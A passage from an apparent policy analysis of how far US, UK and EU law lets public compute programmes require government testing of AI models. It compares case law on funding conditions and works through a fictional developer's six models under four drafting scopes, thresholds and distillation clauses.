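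Davies also criticised assessments that check security at only one point in time. This matters for an enclave because an employee can copy a file across the boundary the day after an assessor leaves. Contractors complained that government offices marked CUI inconsistently, and a company can't keep protected files in one place if it doesn't know which files they are. A compute programme would have the same problem if its agreement never defined "made with public compute".

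Universities also wanted changes. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, their technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

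Many contractors have continued their CMMC efforts despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by the cybersecurity firm Redspin, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, and their security spending had barely changed. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed to certification.

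### Laboratories, data and models compared

A university or contractor that separates its work under these rules complies with them. A developer that trained one model on a public supercomputer and another on its own chips would likewise comply with a model-level condition, even if the private model was more dangerous. US courts have sometimes treated the freedom to do unfunded work through a separate channel as a reason to uphold a funding condition. But separation reliably limits a duty only if someone can check the boundary between funded and unfunded work, which is harder for models than for laboratories.

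| | Stem-cell laboratories | Defence data | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recipients must keep apart | Federal money and ineligible research | CUI and ordinary systems | Supported models and private ones |
| What an auditor can inspect | Invoices, equipment tags, salary records, floor plans | Network diagrams, access settings, security plans | Machine logs, saved weights, training data |
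| What can cross without a clear record | A scientist's knowledge | A photograph of a screen | Model outputs and lessons from experiments |

Laboratories are the easiest of these to audit because a microscope can only be in one room at a time, and universities already employed accountants to allocate the costs of federal grants. Scientists still carried ideas between the private and public projects, but this didn't defeat the rule, which was meant to stop taxpayers from paying for certain research, not to stop federally funded scientists from learning from it.

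Data is harder to separate because it is easy to copy and copying leaves the original in place. An enclave restricts who can open a file and where they can send it. Its owner can test those restrictions, but they won't stop an employee from memorising a drawing or photographing the screen.

Model training combines both problems. Machine time is easy to measure, and auditors can compare saved weights. A privately fine-tuned copy often has weights close enough to the original's that testers with access to both can see the connection. Distillation is harder to detect, because the student model can have an entirely different design and a thousand worked examples from the original would fit in an email attachment.

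A startup with ten engineers can't realistically keep separate teams for public compute and other work, but it could record its training runs, the weights each run started from, and the models that generated its synthetic data. A model-level condition that covered these traceable connections could be audited. If officials also wanted to cover every model that benefited from what an engineer learned on the public machines, they would do better to cover the whole developer, because no record could show where that influence ended.

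## How far US law lets a funding condition reach

American officials need legal authority to make a testing condition cover a whole developer. Congress and the courts have argued for decades about how much of an organisation a funding condition can cover, mostly in disputes about discrimination. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court confined a ban on sex discrimination to the part of a college that received federal aid. Congress reversed that result four years later, but for most private companies it set the coverage somewhere between the funded project and the whole firm.

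### Grove City and the Restoration Act

Grove City College, a private school in Pennsylvania, took no money directly from the federal government. But about 140 of its 2,200 students had federal grants, so the Department of Education told it to sign an assurance that it would comply with Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. The college refused, and the department moved to cut off the students' grants, although nobody had accused the college of discriminating.

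The Supreme Court decided that a grant to a student was also aid to the college, so the college had to sign. However, Title IX covered only a "program or activity" that received federal aid, which the Court read as the college's financial aid programme, not its classrooms or sports teams. The justices also rejected the college's First Amendment argument, because Congress may attach reasonable and unambiguous conditions to money that a college is free to decline.

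Under a compute programme that followed *Grove City*, machine time for one professor would count as aid to the university, but testers could examine only the model that the professor trained with that time.

In March 1988 Congress passed the Civil Rights Restoration Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act redefined "program or activity" in four anti-discrimination laws, including Title IX and Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally aided programmes. If any part of an organisation receives federal aid, these laws now cover all the operations of a larger unit, whose size depends on the kind of recipient.

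| Recipient | What the Act covers | Equivalent for model testing |
|---|---|---|
| University | The whole university | Models from every laboratory |
| State or local government | The department or agency that gets the aid | Models from that department |
| Company that gets aid "as a whole" | The whole company | All its models |
| Company mainly engaged in education, health care, housing, social services, or parks and recreation | The whole company | All its models |
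| Any other company | The plant or separate facility that gets the aid | Models from that facility |

### A developer with one public allocation

The Act does not require anyone to test AI models, but a future law could use its definitions. Suppose a developer has offices in Boston and Seattle, and its Boston team wins time on a federal supercomputer to train a translation model.

The allocation is for one project, so it probably isn't aid to the company as a whole. The Senate committee that considered the Act gave Chrysler's rescue from bankruptcy as an example of aid to a whole company. The committee did not count money for a limited purpose, such as job training, even if the company could choose which factories to spend it in. By the same reasoning, a government investment in a struggling AI startup would count as aid to the whole startup, while a grant of GPU hours for a named project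 would not.

The developer isn't mainly engaged in any of the listed fields either, though a company that sells AI tutors to schools might be. So the rule for other companies applies, and it covers only the facility that received the aid. If that facility is the Boston office, testers could examine everything the Boston team makes, including models it trains on private chips, but nothing from Seattle.

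This rule suits a car factory better than an AI developer. The Boston team could send a model's weights to Seattle in minutes, and engineers in both cities might work on the same model. The rule also burdens small firms most. A startup with a single office would have to open all its models to testers, while a large company could apply for public compute through a small branch office. Universities would be covered most completely, though their models are usually less worrying than those of the leading companies.

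Civil-rights regulations generally count the use of federal property as aid if the user gets it free or at a reduced price. Biden's order on data centres on federal land required companies to pay fair market value, so a testing law that copied this definition of aid might not cover those data centres.

Title VI's penalties are much narrower than its coverage. An agency that finds discrimination can cut off money only to the programme, or part of it, where the discrimination occurred. A compute law that followed this pattern could require a university to submit every laboratory's models for testing, but if one laboratory hid a model, the law could still let most of the university's laboratories keep their machine time.

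### Authority from Congress

Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs statutory authority to attach a condition to a grant. The human-research officials faced this limit in 1981, when their lawyers found no clear mandate to regulate unfunded studies. Judges may read the statute closely, as a more recent case shows.

In 2025 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Transportation added new terms to grants they had already awarded. Recipients had to certify that they did not operate "any programs" that violated federal anti-discrimination law. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies challenged the terms. In *County of King v. Turner*, the majority of a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that the certification was probably unlawful where it covered programmes without federal aid (McKeown,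 2026). The majority reasoned that Title VI gives agencies power only over aided programmes, which the government's lawyer had conceded at oral argument. The agencies could still demand the certification for aided programmes.

The majority opinion doesn't mention the Restoration Act, so its line between aided and unaided programmes is less clear than it looks. If a city's transport department gets a grant for one bus route, the Act covers the whole department, though normally not the city's libraries. So the judges were right that Title VI doesn't cover everything a city does, but a "program" can be much larger than the project the grant pays for.

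A clause in the homelessness statute lets HUD set conditions to carry out the grant programme "in an effective and efficient manner". HUD relied on it to defend some of its other terms, including a ban on using grant money to promote "gender ideology". Because the clause ends a list of specific duties, such as monitoring the funded project and keeping proper accounts, the majority read it as allowing only similar conditions, not any policy the president favoured. Judge Bumatay, who dissented on this point, thought Congress had left the choice to the department, which could reasonably decide that money for homeless people should not go to unrelated causes.

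An agency with a similarly general power over a compute programme could probably require tests of the models it supports, since testing a funded model resembles monitoring a funded project. It would struggle to use the same clause to justify examining models the programme did not support. The CHIPS Act's ban on expansion in China did not raise this problem because Congress wrote the ban itself.

Congress is also limited in the conditions it can attach to funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but said that conditions may be invalid if they have no connection to the federal interest in the programme. A developer that receives public compute for a translation model could argue that this gives the government no interest in the developer's private biology model.

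*Sabri v. United States* (2004) suggests that a funding condition may reach beyond the funded work. The Court unanimously upheld a law against bribing officials of any organisation that receives more than $10,000 a year in federal benefits, even if the bribe has nothing to do with the federal money. It did so partly because a federal grant frees an organisation's other resources, as chip subsidies and public compute also do. But the criminal law in *Sabri* protects federal money from dishonest officials, and a hidden AI model doesn't threaten the public supercomputer in the same way. Congress would have a better case if it explained in the statute why a developer's private models matter to the compute programme.

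### Terms that recipients can understand

A recipient must also be able to tell what it is agreeing to. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared federal grants to states with contracts and said a state must accept the terms "voluntarily and knowingly". Congress must therefore state its conditions clearly.

One of HUD's terms failed this test. It required recipients to check people's immigration status with a federal system called SAVE or "an equivalent" that the government approved. Nobody had defined an equivalent, and the government acknowledged that a city might have to wait for a later decision to find out whether its system qualified. McKeown concluded that a local government couldn't knowingly accept such an open-ended duty.

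A clause requiring "CAISI testing or an equivalent" would invite the same objection. So would a promise to submit "any model of concern", if officials decided later what that meant. The agreement could specify which models testers may examine, what kind of access they get, and how long they may take. It doesn't need to list every test, which would be impossible because testers keep inventing new ones. *Pennhurst* mainly protects states and local governments, but a company would also want those limits spelled out before it signed.

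Timing also matters. HUD and the Department of Transportation imposed their terms after local governments had won grants and, in some cases, spent millions of dollars in reliance on that funding. A compute programme would face less legal risk if it introduced testing with its next round of awards, since a startup halfway through a training run can't easily move to another machine.

The Ninth Circuit majority also rejected a term in which recipients agreed that compliance with anti-discrimination law was "material" to payment. Trump's May 2025 order on biological research also uses such a term. Under the False Claims Act, whether a violation is material depends on the facts, and the majority thought agencies had no authority to decide this in advance. Bumatay thought the term was a harmless statement that the law was important. Officials drafting a testing condition can avoid the dispute by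 relying instead on a penalty in the agreement, such as repayment at a fixed price per GPU hour.

The court was ruling on an appeal over a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the plaintiffs during the lawsuit, and decided only that the local governments were likely to win. The case also concerned grants made under particular statutes. A department that leases land or buys a service acts under different powers, which could allow terms that a grant statute does not.

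### Speech outside the funded programme

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what even Congress can require in return for funding. The government may not make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one it has no duty to offer. Most of the cases relevant to compute concern free speech.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, restrictions on federal money for family planning. Clinics that took the money could not counsel patients about abortion within the funded project, and they had to keep the project physically and financially separate from any abortion work. The majority reasoned that the government had merely chosen what to pay for. A clinic could still provide abortions or campaign for abortion rights through a separate programme.

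The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded work against HIV and AIDS abroad but required most recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some health groups wanted to stay neutral, fearing that such a policy would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the requirement for American groups by six votes to two, holding that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use the money to control what a group said outside the programme.

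The government had suggested that a group could take the money and let an affiliate express a different view. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, reasoning that the group itself still couldn't speak freely if the affiliate was clearly separate, and would look hypocritical if the two were closely linked. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the government may choose partners who share its aims, just as it might prefer to fund a charity that believes in the work.

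The two cases distinguish conditions on funded work from conditions on unfunded work, much as a model-level condition separates the model that used public compute from the developer's other work. But this distinction matters only if the condition restricts or compels speech. The government may impose many duties on an organisation's unfunded activities. For example, a university that receives government aid must obey anti-discrimination law in all its departments.

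A compute programme clearly could not require a startup to declare publicly that advanced AI might cause human extinction. The safety principles suggested earlier, modelled on the 1981 rules for human research, would also need careful wording. They would need to distinguish commitments about what a developer does, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, from opinions, such as the view that AI development should slow down.

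### Whether testing a model affects speech

Testing could impose at least three duties on a developer: giving testers access to a model, publishing their findings, and changing the model's outputs. The speech objection is weakest for access and strongest for changes to outputs.

The closest precedent for access is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Several law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Under the Solomon Amendment, a whole university could lose certain federal funds if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated what schools did and left them free to criticise the military. The Court added that Congress could have required access without offering any money.

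A duty to let testers examine a model looks similar. The developer doesn't have to agree with the testers or repeat their conclusions, and it can dispute their findings in public. Congress could probably also require testing directly under its power over interstate commerce. If so, the unconstitutional conditions doctrine would rarely block an access condition, even one that covered every model the developer owned.

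A developer might reply that a model is itself expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. The objection becomes more serious if testers want the developer to build something new. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and Apple argued that this was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court ruled. A condition could reduce the problem by requiring only existing versions of a model, though testers often prefer a version without safeguards.

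Testing could also expose a developer's trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government did not take a pesticide company's property when it used trade secrets the company had submitted knowing how the government could use them. A developer that signs a clear access term would probably be in a similar position, which is another reason to write down what testers may do with the information.

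Publication raises a harder legal question. If CAISI publishes its own findings, the developer doesn't have to say anything, although it may complain about leaked secrets. If the developer has to publish them, the government is compelling speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of this when a business must disclose plain facts about its product, but they are stricter about opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined subjects such as hate speech and extremism. A model's score on a hacking test is close to a plain fact, but a statement that the model poses an "unacceptable" risk involves a judgement that the developer may not share.

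Changes to outputs raise the hardest question, because judges haven't agreed on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. One view is that developers express themselves through the answers they train a model to give. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this view some support, since the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show its users as expressive. The other view is that nobody chooses the words of a particular answer. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about companies that let AI choose what to show users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

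On either view, the subject of the change matters, since a rule that models must refuse to explain how to make nerve gas is far easier to defend than a rule about how they discuss immigration. Ownership matters too. The government can specify how a model it buys for its own staff should answer, much as it could define the funded counselling in *Rust*. If it demanded the same political tone from every chatbot the company sold, the condition would look much more like the pledge in the HIV case.

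A developer-wide testing condition is therefore most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it requires only access for testing. The programme could also require publication for the models it supports and leave any rules about outputs to general law.

### The fight over diversity certifications

The best recent evidence on developer-wide conditions comes from lawsuits over diversity programmes. In January 2025 Trump ordered every agency to put two terms in its grants and contracts. As the National Endowment for the Arts' *Assurance of Compliance* explains, applicants must agree that compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment, and certify that they operate no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate that law. HUD and the Department of Transportation used similar terms. The order covers "any programs", so a university's certification would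 cover a privately funded mentoring scheme as well as its federal research.

Courts have disagreed about whether this certification violates the First Amendment. In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and several nearby states, lifted an injunction against it (Diaz, 2026). Chief Judge Diaz, writing for the court, admitted that the certification's extension to unfunded programmes "gives us some pause", but reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to run a programme that breaks anti-discrimination law. The plaintiffs feared that officials would treat lawful programmes as illegal. Diaz answered that they had challenged the order as a whole, that its text didn't forbid lawful programmes, and that they could challenge such a decision when it happened.

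The opinion was more protective about a separate order to end "equity-related" grants. The government confirmed that this order wasn't meant to affect activities without federal funding, such as an employee's choice to put pronouns in an email signature. Diaz noted that extending the order to such activities would raise a First Amendment problem, and cited the HIV case.

In April 2025, a federal judge in Chicago had taken a different view of the certification, in a case brought by a nonprofit that helps women enter the skilled trades. The judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment, which generally protects even people who advocate breaking the law, according to Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades*. The two judges differed partly over the word "promoting", because Diaz focused on running an illegal programme while the Chicago judge focused on the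 speech involved in promoting one. The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on 30 January 2026, as Crepeau (2026) reported in *DOJ Pressed on ‘Illegal’ DEI Initiatives at Seventh Circuit*.

The most recent ruling concerns another Trump order, issued in March 2026, which bars federal contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". In October Judge Abelson, whose earlier injunction the Fourth Circuit had lifted, declined to block the order (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Abelson read it as forbidding only intentional discrimination that was already illegal. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the court had also confirmed that the order covered only a contractor's work on the specific contract containing the term. If so, the order is much narrower than the Section 889 ban on using Huawei equipment.

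| Ruling | Condition | Main legal issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago district court, April 2025 | Certification covering any programme | Free speech | Blocked; government appealed |
| Fourth Circuit, February 2026 | Same | Free speech | Allowed for now |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | HUD and Transportation versions | Authority from Congress | Blocked for unaided programmes |
| Maryland district court, October 2026 | Order on federal contractors | Whether the order was too broad | Allowed for now |

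The two appeals courts didn't contradict each other directly, because the Fourth Circuit decided a claim about speech and the Ninth Circuit decided whether two agencies had the power to impose the term. A developer that objected to a testing condition could lose on speech and still win on agency power. Its argument would also be stronger than these plaintiffs' in one respect, because the certification covers laws that already bind recipients, while no general federal law requires a developer to let the government test all its models. A testing condition would create a new duty, so the agency would need clearer authority for it.

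Courts can also protect speech within a funded programme. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered three agencies' cancellation of research grants to the University of California. The court found that the cuts aimed at DEI were probably unconstitutional because they were meant to suppress views the government disliked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). It reversed another part of the injunction, covering terminations by form letter. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The ruling therefore stands but isn't a national precedent. A compute programme that tested or cut off developers because of their politics would face the same challenge, even if its written terms were neutral.

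Agencies have meanwhile kept changing their grant certifications. HHS added a DEI certification to its general grant terms in April 2025 and had removed it by August, according to Feldesman's *HHS Grants Policy Statement Drops Recently Added DEI Certification Requirement* (2025). Early in 2026, the General Services Administration published draft wording that could become the first uniform certification for grant recipients across the government, according to Venable's *GSA Publishes Text of Draft "Illegal DEI" and Other New Certifications* (2026).

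### The new version of form HHS-690

Another HHS form, HHS-690, shows how a condition can spread from one programme to every recipient. Applicants for HHS funding sign it as an assurance that they will obey civil-rights laws. HHS proposed a revision in January 2026 and sent a slightly altered version to the White House budget office for approval on 24 April, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General.

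The January draft removed statements that sex discrimination includes discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. It added laws protecting health workers who object to certain procedures on grounds of conscience, a list of religious non-discrimination rules, and a warning about the False Claims Act. More than 40 organisations objected in American Atheists' *Letter on Health & Human Services Assurance of Compliance Form* (2026), pointing out that most of the religious rules belonged to specific grant programmes but the draft didn't clearly limit them to participants in those programmes. Read literally, the draft could make a cancer laboratory promise to follow rules written for social services it doesn't provide.

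The letter's signatories oppose much of the administration's policy on sex and religion, so their reading may be unfriendly. But their complaint about the drafting is fair, because two of the lists ended with "among others", which left applicants to guess what else they were promising. The signatories also argued that HHS had no authority for some of the additions, since a court had already rejected a similar requirement in a 2019 rule on conscience protections.

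HHS values the form partly because a signed assurance can give the government a contractual claim on top of its statutory powers. That makes loose wording riskier for the recipient. If a compute programme used one standard form for universities, startups and companies on federal land, the form should state beside each testing duty which of these groups must meet it. Otherwise a term meant for a developer with a 100,000-chip data centre could bind a graduate student with a 3,000-hour allocation.

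### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no written constitution that limits funding conditions, but its courts can stop a public body from misusing its powers. In *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), the House of Lords ruled against the council for barring a rugby club from a public recreation ground because the club would not condemn a tour of South Africa in which three of its members took part. The club had done nothing unlawful, and the council could not use its control of the ground to punish it. A duty to test models has a much clearer link to safety than that ban had to the use of a sports field, but a British compute programme would still need a good reason to extend the duty to a developer's private work. In the EU, the principle of proportionality bars EU bodies from going further than a measure's aim requires. Since the AI Act already lets the European Commission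 evaluate general-purpose models, a developer could argue that an EU compute agreement doesn't need to cover them again. The argument would be weaker for a specialised biology model that the Commission has no power to examine.

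## A worked example: one developer, six models, four scopes

Officials who can legally attach a testing condition still have to word it, and the simplest way to compare wordings is to apply them to one case. Suppose a developer called Larkfield wins ten million GPU hours on a public supercomputer, worth $20 million at $2 an hour. That is several times the largest award in the British open call, but less than Sarvam's allocation in India. Larkfield also has its own cluster and a sister company, Larkfield Health. Both companies and all the figures about them below are fictional.

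Between them, the two companies make these models:

- **Model A** is a general language model that Larkfield trains from start to finish on the public machines.
- **Model B** starts on Larkfield's own cluster. After pre-training, Larkfield moves it to the public machines for post-training, which makes it very good at finding flaws in software.
- **Model C** is a small model distilled from A. Larkfield copies A to its own cluster, has it write worked examples, and trains C on them there.
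- **Model D** is a biology model. Larkfield trains it privately, using a method that its engineers discovered during small experiments on the public machines.
- **Model E** is an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. Larkfield trains it on private chips that would have been busy with A if the state had not supplied compute.
- **Model F** is one of five models that Larkfield Health makes on its own chips.

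Larkfield may have ordinary reasons for all of this. It might have pre-trained B before it received the public award, and C might be cheaper to run than A. Recipients may lawfully keep private work separate, as universities did with stem cells, so Larkfield breaks no promise by making a model the agreement doesn't cover. To test that model, officials would have needed a different definition of what the agreement covers.

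### What each term covers

The model-level term covers "models made with the public compute". A second version of that term adds a derivative-model clause, which covers models that the recipient builds from a covered model's weights or trains on its outputs. The site-level term covers models that anyone develops, modifies, runs or stores at the public facility. The developer-level term covers all of Larkfield's models, on any machines.

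| Model | Model-level | Model-level with derivative-model clause | Site-level | Developer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: pre-trained privately, post-trained publicly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| C: distilled privately from A | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D: private, using a method from public experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| E: private, on chips that the award freed | No | No | No | Yes |
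| F: made by an affiliate | No | No | No | No |

All four terms cover A, because Larkfield did all the training on public machines. The site-level term still covers A after a copy leaves the building, since Larkfield developed it there.

It is unclear whether the model-level term covers B, because "made with" could mean wholly, mainly or partly. Larkfield could argue that it made B on its own cluster and only adjusted it on the public one. The derivative-model clause doesn't settle this, because it applies to models derived from a covered model, and B derives from a private base model that the agreement doesn't cover. The site-level term covers B because Larkfield modified it at the facility, and the developer-level term covers it because B belongs to Larkfield.

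The plain model-level term does not cover C because C used no public machine time. The derivative-model clause does, because Larkfield trained C on A's outputs. The site-level term does not cover C because both C and the copy of A ran on the private cluster. If A had generated those outputs at the public facility, it would be uncertain whether the site-level term covered C, as it was under Biden's order. The developer-level term covers C because it is Larkfield's own model.

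The first three terms cover the small experimental models that led to D's training method. They don't cover D itself, because D shares no weights or outputs with those models and was never at the facility. Only the developer-level term covers D and E. E's connection to the public machines is even weaker than D's. Larkfield could train E sooner because the state's help left some chips idle.

None of the terms covers F, because Larkfield Health used no public compute and didn't sign the agreement. Even if Larkfield Health had trained F on A's outputs, the derivative-model clause would not have covered it, because that clause applies only to models the recipient builds.

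### A minimum share of training compute

The agreement has to specify how much public compute makes a model a supported one, because B's position depends on it. A similar question arises for patents under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and small firms keep the inventions they make with federal research money in return for duties such as reporting each invention to the government. According to govinfo's *Title 35—Patents*, the Act applies to research that the government funds "in whole or in part", so it sets no minimum. Similar wording in a compute agreement would clearly cover B, but it would also cover a model that used the public machines only for an afternoon of debugging.

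A minimum share would exclude such trivial cases. The drafter then needs rules for counting compute, and the most detailed official ones are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They help developers work out whether a model passes the AI Act's thresholds. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the systemic-risk threshold, developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

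| Compute used for | Does it count? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Both stages of B |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Yes | A writing examples for C |
| Training models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Merging A with another model |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | A's own training, when counting C |
| Experiments that help only through lessons people learn | No | The experiments behind D |
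| Testing and red-teaming | No | Tests by CAISI |

The compute used to generate rejected data also counts. If A generates 100 examples and Larkfield trains C on the best ten, Larkfield must include the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that rule, B's private and public stages belong to one model, and its public share is easy to define.

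Suppose B has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) and Larkfield pre-trained it on 16 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The guidelines give a standard approximation for large language models of this type: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here is about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Post-training took 700,000 GPU hours on the public machines, or about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations at the rate assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, so the public share is about 9% of the total.

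The drafter could borrow a minimum from existing work. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests counting fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos based that figure on published data on how language models improve with more training. Increasing compute by 14.4% was enough to reduce a model's prediction errors by about 2%, which they considered the smallest change reliably distinguishable from noise.

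Neither minimum would cover B, whose post-training used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training. The EU minimum of one third would also exempt most models like B. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that post-training takes 10 to 20% of a model's total compute, which is 11 to 25% of the compute used before it.

Both figures were designed for other purposes. The EU uses its figure to decide which company is responsible for a model, while Pistillo and Villalobos were looking for improvements in general ability. A model can gain a worrying skill with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an earlier finding that one fine-tuning method drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. For B, 0.1% would be less than 7,000 GPU hours.

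With a 10% minimum, Larkfield could also reduce B's public share by doing more private training, even though the public machines contributed as much as before. A minimum number of public GPU hours would avoid this. If the agreement covered any model trained with more than 5,000 public hours, B would have used 140 times the minimum, while the engineer fixing a bug would usually stay below it. However, a team could still download a strong model and add a dangerous skill in 4,000 hours, and the agreement would not cover the result.

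Any rule about training compute also misses inference compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identified this weakness in laws built around large pre-training runs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute can make up for about 100 times less training. If Larkfield used the public machines only to run E for very long periods, E's public share of training compute would be zero. To cover this, a drafter would need to add "run", as Biden's order did.

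### Models built from a covered model

A minimum share can't cover C, because Larkfield did all the work on C privately. Under the EU rules, the compute used to generate examples with A counts towards C, but the compute used to train A doesn't. Covering C therefore requires a derivative-model clause.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one experiment matched ordinary models with 60% less training compute, and they suggest assuming that distillation can reduce compute by a factor of up to about ten. They worry that a developer could train a powerful "incognito" teacher model, never release it, and use it only to produce a student that stays below the legal threshold. One remedy they propose is to cover any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. The equivalent rule in a compute agreement is that any student of a supported model is also a supported model.

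Such a rule would mostly apply to developers who aren't trying to avoid testing. *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. Distillation is generally the worse choice if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student. Larkfield already has A, so making C is an obvious way to save compute. Training a secret teacher just to keep one student away from testers would usually waste compute.

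The clause should mention outputs as well as weights. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a category of "covered model derivatives", all of which started as copies of a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos think this could have included distillation, but a student model with its own design and freshly trained weights isn't obviously a copy. The clause should also specify whether outputs include scores, because A can shape a new model by grading its answers during training, without writing any of the training examples.

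It is harder to say where the chain should end. If Larkfield distils C into a smaller model, and that into another, the agreement could eventually cover dozens of minor models. Once A is public, its answers will spread across the internet, and Larkfield will collect some of them whenever it gathers new training data. The EU guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. If a compute agreement copied that exclusion unchanged, Larkfield could post A's worked examples on a website and then train C on them without those examples counting. The exclusion should apply only to data that neither the recipient nor its affiliates published.

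### The Bayh-Dole test and private projects

The Bayh-Dole Act covers an invention that comes partly from public research and partly from private work if it was "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in the publicly funded work. In patent law, an inventor conceives an invention by forming a complete idea of it, and reduces it to practice by making it work. Either step is enough, so the Act still applies if a scientist has the idea in a federally funded laboratory and later builds the device with a company's money.

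A compute agreement could similarly cover any model that the recipient conceived or first made to work in the supported project. Model A would meet both conditions. Whether Model D was conceived in the project would depend on what the engineers had in mind at the time. If they planned the biology model itself, the agreement would cover it. If they discovered only a general training method, they conceived the method there but not the model. Larkfield could influence the answer by waiting until the project ended to write down its plans for Model D.

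Combining the two sources of wording would wrongly exclude B from the agreement. On the EU view, B is a single model from the start of pre-training. Larkfield first made that model work on its own cluster, so B would fail a Bayh-Dole test. A drafter who used both rules would need to add that the agreement covers any model the recipient substantially changes with public compute.

In the regulations under the Act, eCFR's *§ 401.1 Scope* allows a privately funded project to be closely related to a government one and still be free of its conditions, as long as the private work falls outside what the funded project planned and committed to do and takes nothing away from it. The regulation's example is a government project that seeks scientific understanding, alongside an industry project that turns the new knowledge into usable technology. It doesn't matter much that one project uses what the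 other discovered, because most inventions draw on years of research by many people. D fits this description closely.

An even closer parallel to E is a university that buys an instrument with government funds and later uses it for a privately funded invention. The Act normally doesn't cover that invention because it did not come from the government-funded work, and E's chips never even belonged to the government.

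The regulation is stricter about mixing money within one project. Recipients can add private funds to speed up government-sponsored research, but keeping separate accounts doesn't by itself free the resulting inventions from the Act. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could not exempt B from testing just by recording its public post-training under a different budget code.

When NIST revised the rules, it proposed removing the passage on related projects. NIST (2023) recorded that two commenters objected because the passage helped them decide which inventions the Act covered, and it is still in force. If an agency disputes a recipient's claim that private research produced an invention, the recipient can appeal. A compute agreement would need a similar procedure, because Larkfield and the programme could disagree in good faith about D.

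This example borrows only wording from the Act. The Act wouldn't usually apply to time on a public supercomputer, because the same regulation says it isn't meant to cover people who merely use government-owned research facilities with normal technical help.

An agreement could go further than Bayh-Dole and cover the first model that Larkfield trains with each method it discovered using public compute. But developers make many small improvements at once, and two engineers might disagree about which experiment taught them something. Tracing a method to an experiment may become easier as AI agents do more of the research, since their logs show what they tried and read. Research by agents would also need its own rule. The EU guidelines exclude experiments that help only through lessons that humans learn, which leaves open how to treat experiments by an AI agent that then designs the next model.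 Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if people and several models all contributed to a discovery, someone has to decide how much each contribution mattered.

No definition of a supported model can sensibly include E. Its only link to the programme is that Larkfield had more chips to spare, and the same is true of everything else on the private cluster. Officials who think this indirect help justifies testing should use a developer-level term.

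### Job records and audit

A rule about B or C is useful only if someone can find out how Larkfield made them. The public operator's job logs and the training records suggested earlier for startups would together show that B arrived from the private cluster and that A generated the examples for C.

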